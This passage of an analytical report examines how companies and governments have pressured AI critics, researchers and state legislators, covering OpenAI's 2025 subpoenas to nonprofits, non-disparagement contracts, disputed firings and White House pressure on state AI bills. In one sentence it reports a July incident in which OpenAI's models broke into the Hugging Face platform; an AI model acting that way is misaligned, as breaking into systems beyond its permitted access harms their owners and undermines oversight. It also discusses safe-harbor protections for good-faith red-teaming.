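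Glantz continued to study the industry until he retired in 2020. Brown & Williamson's lawsuit failed to recover the leaked documents or stop the research, and the documents gave him more to study. The best-known account of the campaign against him is an article he co-wrote. It draws on the companies' own files, which makes it more reliable than memory alone, but it is not independent.

James Enstrom, an epidemiologist in the same university system as Glantz, has also accused him of this kind of behaviour. Enstrom co-wrote a 2003 study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found no significant link between second-hand smoke and deaths from heart disease or lung cancer. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he says that Glantz "continually attacked me and my research" and that he spent four years defending his integrity. It was legitimate to publicise the study's funding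 and criticise its methods. It would not have been legitimate to make false claims about Enstrom's honesty, but the evidence that Glantz did so comes from Enstrom himself.

### Researchers of online platforms

The closest recent parallel to AI research is social media research, where companies also control much of the data that outsiders need. In July 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. X accused CCDH of breaking the site's terms in how it collected data, and sought tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

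In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit against CCDH, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts throw out weak claims over public speech early. He wrote that the suit was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech" and suggested that X might also want to discourage other critics. He did not decide whether CCDH's figures were accurate. X said they were misleading but had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH's statements were false.

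X appealed, but the lawsuit did not stop CCDH from publishing reports on the company. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on CCDH's British chief executive, Imran Ahmed, who lived in the United States. This threatened him more personally than the lawsuit had, though a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the abuse of online platforms, was less resilient. It had helped run a project that tracked false claims about the 2020 election and reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and conservative activists sued the university and its researchers. These attackers were politicians and campaigners rather than an industry. They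 could legitimately ask how closely the project had worked with officials, but the demands extended to years of emails and the work of students.

Stanford spent millions of dollars on its defence. The observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, left his post in 2023, and Stanford let the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta, expire in 2024. In June 2024, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the observatory down. Stanford denied dismantling it and said its child-safety work would continue, but the rapid research on elections ended. The observatory's original funding was also running out, so the legal pressure may not have been the only cause.

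The University of Washington was Stanford's main partner in the 2020 project. It faced the same congressional investigation and received many public-records requests, but its researchers still studied rumours about the 2024 election as they spread. Two universities are a small sample, but the difference between them suggests that an employer's willingness to continue the work may matter as much as the severity of the attack.

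### Who stopped, who continued and who stayed away

The evidence is strongest that attacks harm scientists without stopping their work. Needleman, Olivieri and Glantz all kept working on the subjects that made them targets, and official findings or court records confirm much of what they went through. But all three were established researchers and, as with Nader, people remember them partly because they did not give in.

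There is also good evidence that some targets stop their work. The clearest cases are the 14 or so researchers in Kempner's survey who dropped studies and the election team at Stanford, both of whom faced pressure from politicians. The evidence about companies is weaker, although Evans-Reeves and colleagues mention earlier interviews in which people described being driven out of tobacco control. For *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023) interviewed 29 tobacco-control researchers and campaigners from around the world, who described legal threats, online harassment and death threats. But like the review, these interviews probably missed many people who had left the field.

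Much less is known about colleagues who were never targets. The University of Bath review mentions an academic whose co-authors took their names off papers for fear of a lawsuit. Some of Needleman's colleagues shunned him because they worried about being associated with him, according to a history quoted in *Remembering Herb Needleman* (Halpern, 2017). But other scientists still studied lead, and by 1991 they had replicated his work more than a dozen times despite years of hostility from the industry. Those studies came before the misconduct charge, so they cannot show whether the charge deterred anyone later.

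The best evidence of wider avoidance concerns X. In 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed people who studied the platform. Reuters reported that they had cancelled, paused or changed more than 100 projects, and that most feared X might sue them over their findings or use of data. But X had also ended free access to its data that year, which would have stopped many of the projects anyway. The survey could not separate the two causes, and people with a grievance against X may have been more likely to answer it.

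Counting research projects before and after an attack might not show whether it had deterred scientists. Kempner could not use the NIH's public database to check whether research on sexuality had declined, because scientists had removed the words she would have searched for.

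## Pressure on AI researchers, employees and advocacy groups

The scientists who stood up to the lead, drug and tobacco industries were mostly well established. Many critics of AI companies are more vulnerable. Some work for advocacy groups with only a few staff, some work for the companies themselves, and outside researchers often need a company's permission to study its most advanced models. The best-documented attack on such critics is a set of subpoenas that OpenAI sent in 2025.

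### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to turn the business that the nonprofit controlled into a more conventional for-profit company. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and ran its competitor xAI, was suing to stop the change and had also offered to buy the company for $97.4 billion. In counterclaims filed that April, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" and asked the court to stop Musk's attacks. In August a judge ruled that Musk must face those claims, Malay Mail (2025) reported. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was secretly organising its critics.

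At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to an NBC News article excerpted in the San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The foundation was one of them. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (The Verge) also names Encode, the campaign group Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. The seventh was the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had published a long critical report on OpenAI with the Tech Oversight Project (2025) that June.

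Encode had played a small part in the lawsuit by filing an amicus brief, in which an outsider advises the court, that supported some of Musk's arguments. Michael Page, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, wrote that the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had filed nothing in the case but, like Encode, had campaigned against the restructuring. Page was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups on one of those campaigns.

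One evening in August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode itself received one too. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz transcribed in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*:

| Documents OpenAI wanted from Encode | Limited to Musk, Meta or a takeover bid? |
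|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination on OpenAI with Musk, Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute | Mostly |
| Messages exchanged with any of them about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Mostly |
| Donations from Musk | Yes |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | No |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
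| Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Any bid to buy OpenAI or its assets | Yes |

The broad requests would have covered communications with legislators and journalists, though none of them mentions either group. Calvin said that OpenAI was asking for his private messages about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was still debating the bill. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at home in Oklahoma. It covered all the group's funders and every document about OpenAI's governance, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Page said LASST had to answer questions about two other California bills, including SB 1047.

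### OpenAI's defence and its critics

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story on X in October 2025. He had not wanted a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill, he told Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

Kwon answered that Encode had joined the lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, so it was reasonable to ask whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas "a routine step in litigation" and said that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents on a subject and then negotiate. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that the one in this case had called Calvin beforehand. Kwon maintained that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But in what was ordinary lobbying, the company had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had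 signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin argued that this would have exempted OpenAI from much of the law.

OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary described the effort as a way to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The general worry had some basis. Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and the 2026 elections showed that people with a stake in one AI company will pay for campaigns that hurt another. But Calvin and Johnston said that Musk had never funded their groups, and Page pointed out that Encode's brief included information about its funding.

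Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the company, writing that he was speaking out at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" and that OpenAI should take part in debates about AI laws. But he warned that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported. Achiam kept a senior position. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded his small team and made him its chief futurist, a change it described as routine reorganisation.

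The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Mowshowitz thought Kwon's reply made this harder to believe, because Kwon defended the requests instead of apologising for them.

### How the matter ended

*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from gathering more material on Musk's takeover offer or any part Meta and Zuckerberg played in it. Some of OpenAI's requests to Encode were also about these subjects, but the ruling concerned the offer, not SB 53 or the names of a charity's donors.

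Encode objected to the subpoena and handed over no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, while Kwon described polite exchanges between the two sides' lawyers. Kwon then said the evidence-gathering stage of the case was over. Encode therefore kept its documents without a court deciding whether OpenAI was entitled to them.

OpenAI completed its restructuring later that October. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed his claims, according to PBS's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). Because the verdict was based on the filing deadline, it did not settle who was behind OpenAI's critics. On a web page about Musk's conduct, OpenAI accuses him of running a smear campaign through intermediaries and of coordinating with Zuckerberg, but it does not accuse any of the seven nonprofits there of taking part.

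### Whether the subpoenas were retaliation

The subpoenas burdened particular organisations and people, including two who received them at home, so they were more than arguments against a proposal. They also followed oversight work. But Page's observation that the recipients had all campaigned against the restructuring fits both sides' accounts. A company would have chosen these groups whether it wanted to punish its critics or to find Musk's hidden allies in the campaign against it.

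OpenAI asked Encode for more than it needed. It could have found out whether Musk was funding the group by asking for his donations and messages, without also demanding everything Encode had written about SB 53 and documents about OpenAI's own governance, most of which OpenAI already had. Kwon fairly pointed out that lawyers narrow such demands through negotiation. But negotiating also requires lawyers, and their cost is a far greater burden on a group with three full-time employees than on OpenAI.

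OpenAI did not hide its role. It sent the subpoenas in its own name, and Kwon published the text.

The accuracy of OpenAI's accusations is less clear. Kwon wrote that some of the groups campaigning against the restructuring, such as the Midas Project, were "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old. That would put its founding in about March 2024, weeks after Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the date. But Kwon offered no evidence that the lawsuit and the group's founding were connected, and Johnston had criticised Musk's own company even more harshly than OpenAI.

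The demand for Encode's SB 53 papers looks like retaliation because it had little to do with Musk and concerned a law that OpenAI wanted to change. The case for retaliation is weaker for the narrower requests, and weakest for the questions to the Future of Life Institute about Musk, who had funded it. No internal OpenAI document has shown what the company intended. If Lee was right about unsupervised lawyers, the demand may not have been meant as punishment, though it burdened Encode just as heavily.

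### What the subpoenas did to their targets

Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and a colleague told Goldman that it was "terrifying" to have such a valuable company pursue them. Neither Encode nor the Midas Project has published the hours it spent or the legal fees it paid. Answering even a modest demand would strain a group this small. If the work occupied one of Encode's three full-time employees for a month, the group would lose a third of its full-time work that month.

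Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after they saw news coverage of its involvement in the lawsuit, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. Johnston said that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation could. This is his account alone, and the brokers' decision was not OpenAI's. But if he is right, the publicity that brings small groups sympathy may also make insurers see them as a bad risk.

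The groups whose later work is easiest to follow did not retreat:

- In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported.
- That April Calvin was due to speak at Harvard about Encode's work on OpenAI's restructuring, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. In a later news story reposted by Encode (2026), he said OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047.
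- In September the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), which Encode and LASST had both supported, examined whether OpenAI was keeping the 20 promises it had made to the two attorneys general. It criticised the company's oversight of a July incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but gave it credit for having delayed some model releases.

This is good evidence that the subpoenas did not silence Encode or the Midas Project. It is weaker evidence about Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation and the other recipients, and it does not show how much more Encode and the Midas Project would have done with the time and money they lost.

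The subpoenas may have had more effect on people who never received one. A former employee who tells an advocacy group about a safety problem, or a legislator's aide who asks it for advice on a bill, usually expects the conversation to stay private. Both now know that OpenAI has demanded such messages. They might say less or stop writing things down, and the group would probably never learn why. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the subpoenas had unsettled nonprofit leaders, but so had the close ties between OpenAI's foundation and its business, and the lack of any required minimum payout. The report is therefore only weak evidence of a wider chilling effect.

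### Contracts that kept former employees quiet

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them from ever criticising the company. The agreement also forbade them from revealing that it existed. People who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay.

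Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. He said the equity he was prepared to give up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

After Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said he had not known about the clause allowing it and was embarrassed by it. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from their agreements not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Piper also found that Altman had signed company documents containing the power to take back equity, which made his claim not to have known harder to believe. Achiam later called the episode OpenAI's "most significant crisis to date" but was reassured by how quickly the company corrected it.

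If Altman's account is accurate, OpenAI never punished anyone under the clause. But a threat like this works best when nobody defies it, as in the iceberg model of campaign money. This threat was also far more precise than that of an election campaign, because each employee could calculate exactly how much money criticism might cost them.

There is some evidence that the agreements had held back criticism. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief under their own names supporting Musk's case. The judge rejected it because it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions. Some of these people might have spoken out even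 under the agreements, as Kokotajlo did, but the contracts probably discouraged them.

Anthropic, which supports stricter AI laws than most of its competitors, had used non-disparagement agreements too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company's standard severance agreements had included them, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the practice conflicted with the company's mission, that Anthropic was removing the terms, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising a safety concern. Such clauses are common in American severance deals, so they are weak evidence that a company wants to hide danger, but they can still keep it hidden.

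### Disputed dismissals

Firing an employee can be a more direct form of retaliation, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the employee was fired for giving a warning, as two recent disputes show.

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He said it had fired him that September, days after he made his most detailed written complaints about safety. He had warned that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

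The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president in charge of product policy, after she objected to a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic material for adults. The company told her she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister said the allegation was "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

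In each case, the employee raised concerns and then lost their job. This could have been retaliation, but the working relationship could also have been failing for other reasons. Companies usually say little about personnel matters, and former employees have a reason to present themselves as whistleblowers. Performance reviews and managers' messages could help settle such disputes, but they normally become public only if a case goes far enough in court. Beiermeister's objections are also a borderline case of oversight, because she was advising her employer about its own product rather than informing a regulator or the public.

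The two cases do not show how common retaliation is at AI companies. Employees who settle privately or never complain leave no public record, and most of those who leave on good terms do not make the news. SB 53's whistleblower rules may make more disputes public, so retaliation could appear to increase even if it does not.

### Pressure without an attack

Companies can also limit what employees publish without firing anyone. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left after telling colleagues that his team was being pulled between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Kwon told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on difficult subjects, because it was responsible for putting the technology into the world. A company does not have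 to publish every study it pays for, but if it publishes only the reassuring ones, legislators who rely on its research will get a misleading picture.

Outside evaluators and watchdogs face a similar problem because they need models and internal data that only the companies can provide. When Not For Private Gain tried to judge whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the attorneys general, much of the relevant information was not public. A company can keep information private without meaning to punish anyone, so this is dependence rather than retaliation. The company may have good reasons, such as protecting security or trade secrets, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

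Depending on a company for access could influence an evaluator even if the company never makes a threat. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an evaluator hopes to examine a company's models every year for five years, and that one refusal would end the arrangement. If its chance of being invited back each year is 90 per cent after a mild report but 60 per cent after a harsh one, it could expect about 3.7 further visits after the mild report and 1.4 after the harsh one. It might soften a sentence to protect the later visits, and might even be right to do so if they would reveal something more important. A well-known evaluator with several companies to work with might resist this pressure, but a newer one with a single company's cooperation may find it harder.

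Companies can reduce the problem by promising evaluators access in advance, because an evaluator that cannot insist on access has more reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI's 2025 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, provides for outside testing. However, Not For Private Gain found that the narrower document OpenAI wrote in 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input". The difference matters because OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the narrower document.

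### Terms of service

Researchers need an account to test publicly available models, and most companies forbid users from trying to produce harmful output or get around a model's safeguards. Safety researchers may have to do this in their work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that these terms discouraged independent research because researchers risked suspension or legal action. It proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

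Some large developers already offered similar protection to people looking for security flaws. It did not always cover research on bias, copyright or dangerous advice, and a company might reserve the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

Gary Marcus and Reid Southen reported in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024 that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen after he published his first results, then banned a new account he opened to continue. The company could say that he had broken its rules, and it had a legitimate interest in stopping users from copying films. But Southen was documenting a problem rather than selling the copies, so the bans may well have been retaliation.

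AI companies have an obvious reason to forbid harmful requests in their terms of service, since they cannot easily tell a researcher asking for a bomb recipe from someone who plans to build a bomb. This makes the terms different from a subpoena for a charity's messages about a bill. But they could still deter research, especially by students and freelancers who cannot call on a university's lawyers or ask someone senior at the company to restore an account.

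### Jobs, funding and self-censorship

Many AI researchers also expect to work for the companies they might criticise. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70 per cent of new American PhDs specialising in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. An earlier study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies.

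These figures show how many people might have a reason to be careful about what they say, but not how many are. A graduate may join an AI company for the pay, for the best computers or because it seems the most useful place to work on safety. Professors who take a company's money may criticise it anyway. The pressure can also be in the opposite direction, as when a researcher who relies on donors worried about catastrophic AI risks hesitates to publish evidence that a particular risk is small.

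No adequate survey of self-censorship among AI researchers appears to exist. Surveyors would have to ask a broad sample, including people who had left the field, whether they had dropped a study or softened a finding, and which company, funder or politician had worried them. Kempner knew which health researchers to ask because their critics had named them. Nobody has such a list for AI, and researchers who fear for their next job or their access to a model have good reason not to answer.

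## Government pressure on AI rule-makers, and industry's part in it

Governments can pressure AI overseers in ways companies cannot, such as by withholding public money from a state or barring a campaigner from the country. In 2026 the Trump administration did more visible damage to state AI bills than the industry's election spending had, and several legislators publicly said they had backed down because of federal pressure. AI companies had asked the government to override state laws, but there is much less evidence that they prompted its actions against particular bills and people.

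### The executive order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which appeared in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some state laws might force AI models to give false answers. He wanted preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. Only Congress or the courts could override the state laws, so Trump told his officials to put pressure on the states by other means:

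- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on the list would lose part of their federal broadband grants, as far as the law allowed. The threat covered "non-deployment" money, which states can spend on things like training workers rather than on building networks.
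- Other agencies were to consider giving some grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or promised not to enforce it.

Trump also said the preemption law he would propose to Congress would spare state child safety laws. The order did not extend this exemption to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children.

The lawsuits would be an ordinary way to settle who has the power to regulate AI. The funding conditions are closer to punishment, because a state could lose money for rural internet access over a law about something else. The administration argued that conflicting AI laws could themselves undermine the broadband programme. But the threat works like the penalty that kept Santa Cruz from taxing soda.

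### What the companies asked for

AI companies publicly lobbied for preemption. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for a national AI plan in March 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI suggested protecting companies from state rules on the security of the most advanced models if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models. TechTarget reported that Google asked the government to preempt "a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on the most advanced models. Sludge (2025) named OpenAI, Meta and the driverless-car company Waymo as leaders of the lobbying for preemption, and reported that all three sent lobbyists to a gathering of Democratic governors shortly before Trump signed the order.

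Meta spent $19.8 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump*, but that total covers every subject Meta lobbied on, not just AI. The industry was also divided. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly opposed an earlier proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years.

These records show that several large companies wanted the federal government to override state laws, but not that any company suggested taking away broadband money. OpenAI had proposed federal review in return for relief from state rules, but Trump attacked the state rules without setting up any such review.

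### Utah's transparency bill

The first state bill known to have stalled under direct White House pressure was HB 286, sponsored by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents, and protected employees who raised safety concerns. A state House committee approved it unanimously.

On 12 February 2026 the White House sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a memo opposing HB 286, a state bill sponsored by Fiefia. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported that White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without proposing changes that would make it acceptable. Fiefia later confirmed to NPR that he had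 received no explanation of what the memo meant (Michigan Public, *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The bill never reached a full House vote.

Utah's Republican leaders cited national security rather than fear. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he could understand the administration's worry about states interfering in national security and promised to keep studying the bill. The bill's Senate sponsor also mentioned national security but did not explain the concern, according to the Utah radio station KUER (2026). Schultz may have been sincere, but the committee had backed the bill unanimously before the memo arrived, so the White House almost certainly caused the change.

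The memo opposed a bill but did not attack its author, so it was not retaliation. The opposition was unusually blunt because nobody had explained the objection, so legislators could not answer it. In March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, blamed David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. In a statement from the group, Carson said the memo proved that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way". But the memo names neither Sacks nor any company, and Carson also runs Public First. Companies had a motive to want the bill to fail, and Sacks had connections with the industry, but it is an inference that either influenced the White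 House.

### Other Republican states

The Wall Street Journal found that the White House had lobbied against AI bills in at least six Republican-controlled states, according to PYMNTS. The bills in the other five had different fates:

| State | Proposal | Federal pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Rules for advanced models and chatbots | Call to the sponsor | Sponsor dropped the rules for advanced models |
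| Nebraska | Risk management and transparency | Talks with legislators | Legislators narrowed it to chatbots |
| Missouri | Liability for harm done by AI | Threat to broadband money, then a call | Debate stalled; sponsor kept redrafting |
| Louisiana | Nearly 20 bills | Threat to broadband money | Legislators shelved at least a third |
| Florida | Governor Ron DeSantis's limits on AI | Contact with the House speaker | Stalled |

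The most direct evidence comes from Tennessee, where Senator Ken Yager told a committee on 7 April that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House", after a phone call that morning, Axios reported. Two weeks earlier he had promoted the fuller version to another committee, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

In Missouri, two Republican senators held up Joe Nicola's bill because they feared losing broadband money. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, puts the amount at almost $90 million, while MultiState puts it at $900 million. Nicola then called the White House, where an official told him that the bill was too broad and some of its penalties were "a bit steep". By April he was on his eleventh draft, but he said the funding threat "makes me want to push back even harder". Some Louisiana legislators also said they were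 worried about the funding, and others said they were worried about slowing innovation in fields such as health care, according to Business Report's *Louisiana pulls back on AI regulation after pressure from White House*.

This is stronger evidence of deterrence than anything known about the campaign against Alex Bores, because legislators cited the pressure and changed their bills soon afterwards. The changes also match what the White House wanted. In Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, rules for chatbots survived but broader rules for AI developers did not. The chatbot rules may have survived because they were more popular, but the unanimous vote in Utah suggests the broader rules were popular too.

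Fear and loyalty are harder to tell apart. Republican legislators may defer to a Republican president because they trust him or want his support, even if they expect no punishment. The broadband threat explains the retreat best in Missouri and Louisiana, where legislators mentioned the money.

### States that legislated anyway

The order did not stop states from trying to regulate AI. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's policy director (Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026). The Illinois legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that drew on the California and New York safety laws and went further than either by requiring developers to hire independent auditors. Its Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, called the state "pretty independent" in dismissing Trump's threat.

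The administration was also slow to carry out its threats. The attorney general created the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared, weeks after the deadline. In June the Associated Press found no sign that the government had withheld money over a state's AI law. States Newsroom reported that New Mexico was waiting for $293 million in broadband funds, but a delay alone does not show that AI laws were the reason. Legislators in Missouri and Louisiana had reacted to a penalty the government had not imposed, as in the iceberg model.

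Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that removed the duty to prevent discrimination and instead required companies to tell people when AI had influenced a decision about them.

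This retreat began before xAI's lawsuit. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and according to EPIC, a privacy group, he had also supported a ten-year halt to state AI regulation. Legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, and Polis's working group had published a draft replacement three weeks before xAI sued. Priebe and Riley (2026) conclude in *Colorado's AI Reset* that business pressure and the working group did most to shape the new law, while federal pressure made legislators act faster.

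In May, Minnesota legislators voted 197 to 1 to ban tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued in late July, days before the law took effect. The Justice Department told the court that the law went further than federal law and could even cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). But the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reported.

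On 4 September the judge refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban while xAI's lawsuit continued. He wrote that the company's delay in suing "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", as quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

In Colorado and Minnesota, xAI's part in the federal action is on record because it was the plaintiff and the government supported its case. Both were open challenges to laws, and neither sought to punish the legislators who wrote them. Members of Congress also pursued preemption openly. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House published a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The public could examine and dispute that draft, but not what was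 said in a telephone call to Tennessee.

### The visa bans

The US government has also penalised people for overseeing technology companies abroad. On 23 December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how large online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. The others were Imran Ahmed of CCDH, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who run HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

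Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to force American platforms to censor Americans. The administration genuinely disagreed with Europe about free speech, and some of its complaints were specific. In August 2024, for example, Breton published a letter warning Musk about the law just before Musk interviewed Trump on X. The European Commission said at the time that it had not approved the letter.

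But the bans punished people for past work rather than opposing a rule. Breton had left office more than a year earlier, so excluding him could not change any of his decisions. The bans were therefore retaliation, and could also warn current officials that they might be barred from the United States for enforcing the law.

Ahmed had the most to lose because he was a permanent US resident with an American wife and child. He sued and within two days won a temporary order blocking his detention. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had surveyed researchers about X's threats, later challenged the wider visa policy in court.

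European regulators did not visibly retreat. The Commission had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act earlier that December, and in January 2026 it opened a new investigation into sexualised images made by xAI's chatbot, Grok. CCDH also kept working, and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million such images in 11 days. Minnesota's attorney general later used that figure when defending the state's ban. None of this shows whether officials became more cautious in private, or whether foreign researchers living in the United States avoided the subject.

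The platforms' role is partly documented. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would work with Trump to resist foreign governments pushing for more censorship. X had already sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Both companies stood to gain from weaker European enforcement, but this does not show that either asked for the visa bans.

### When the company is the target

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with military contractors.

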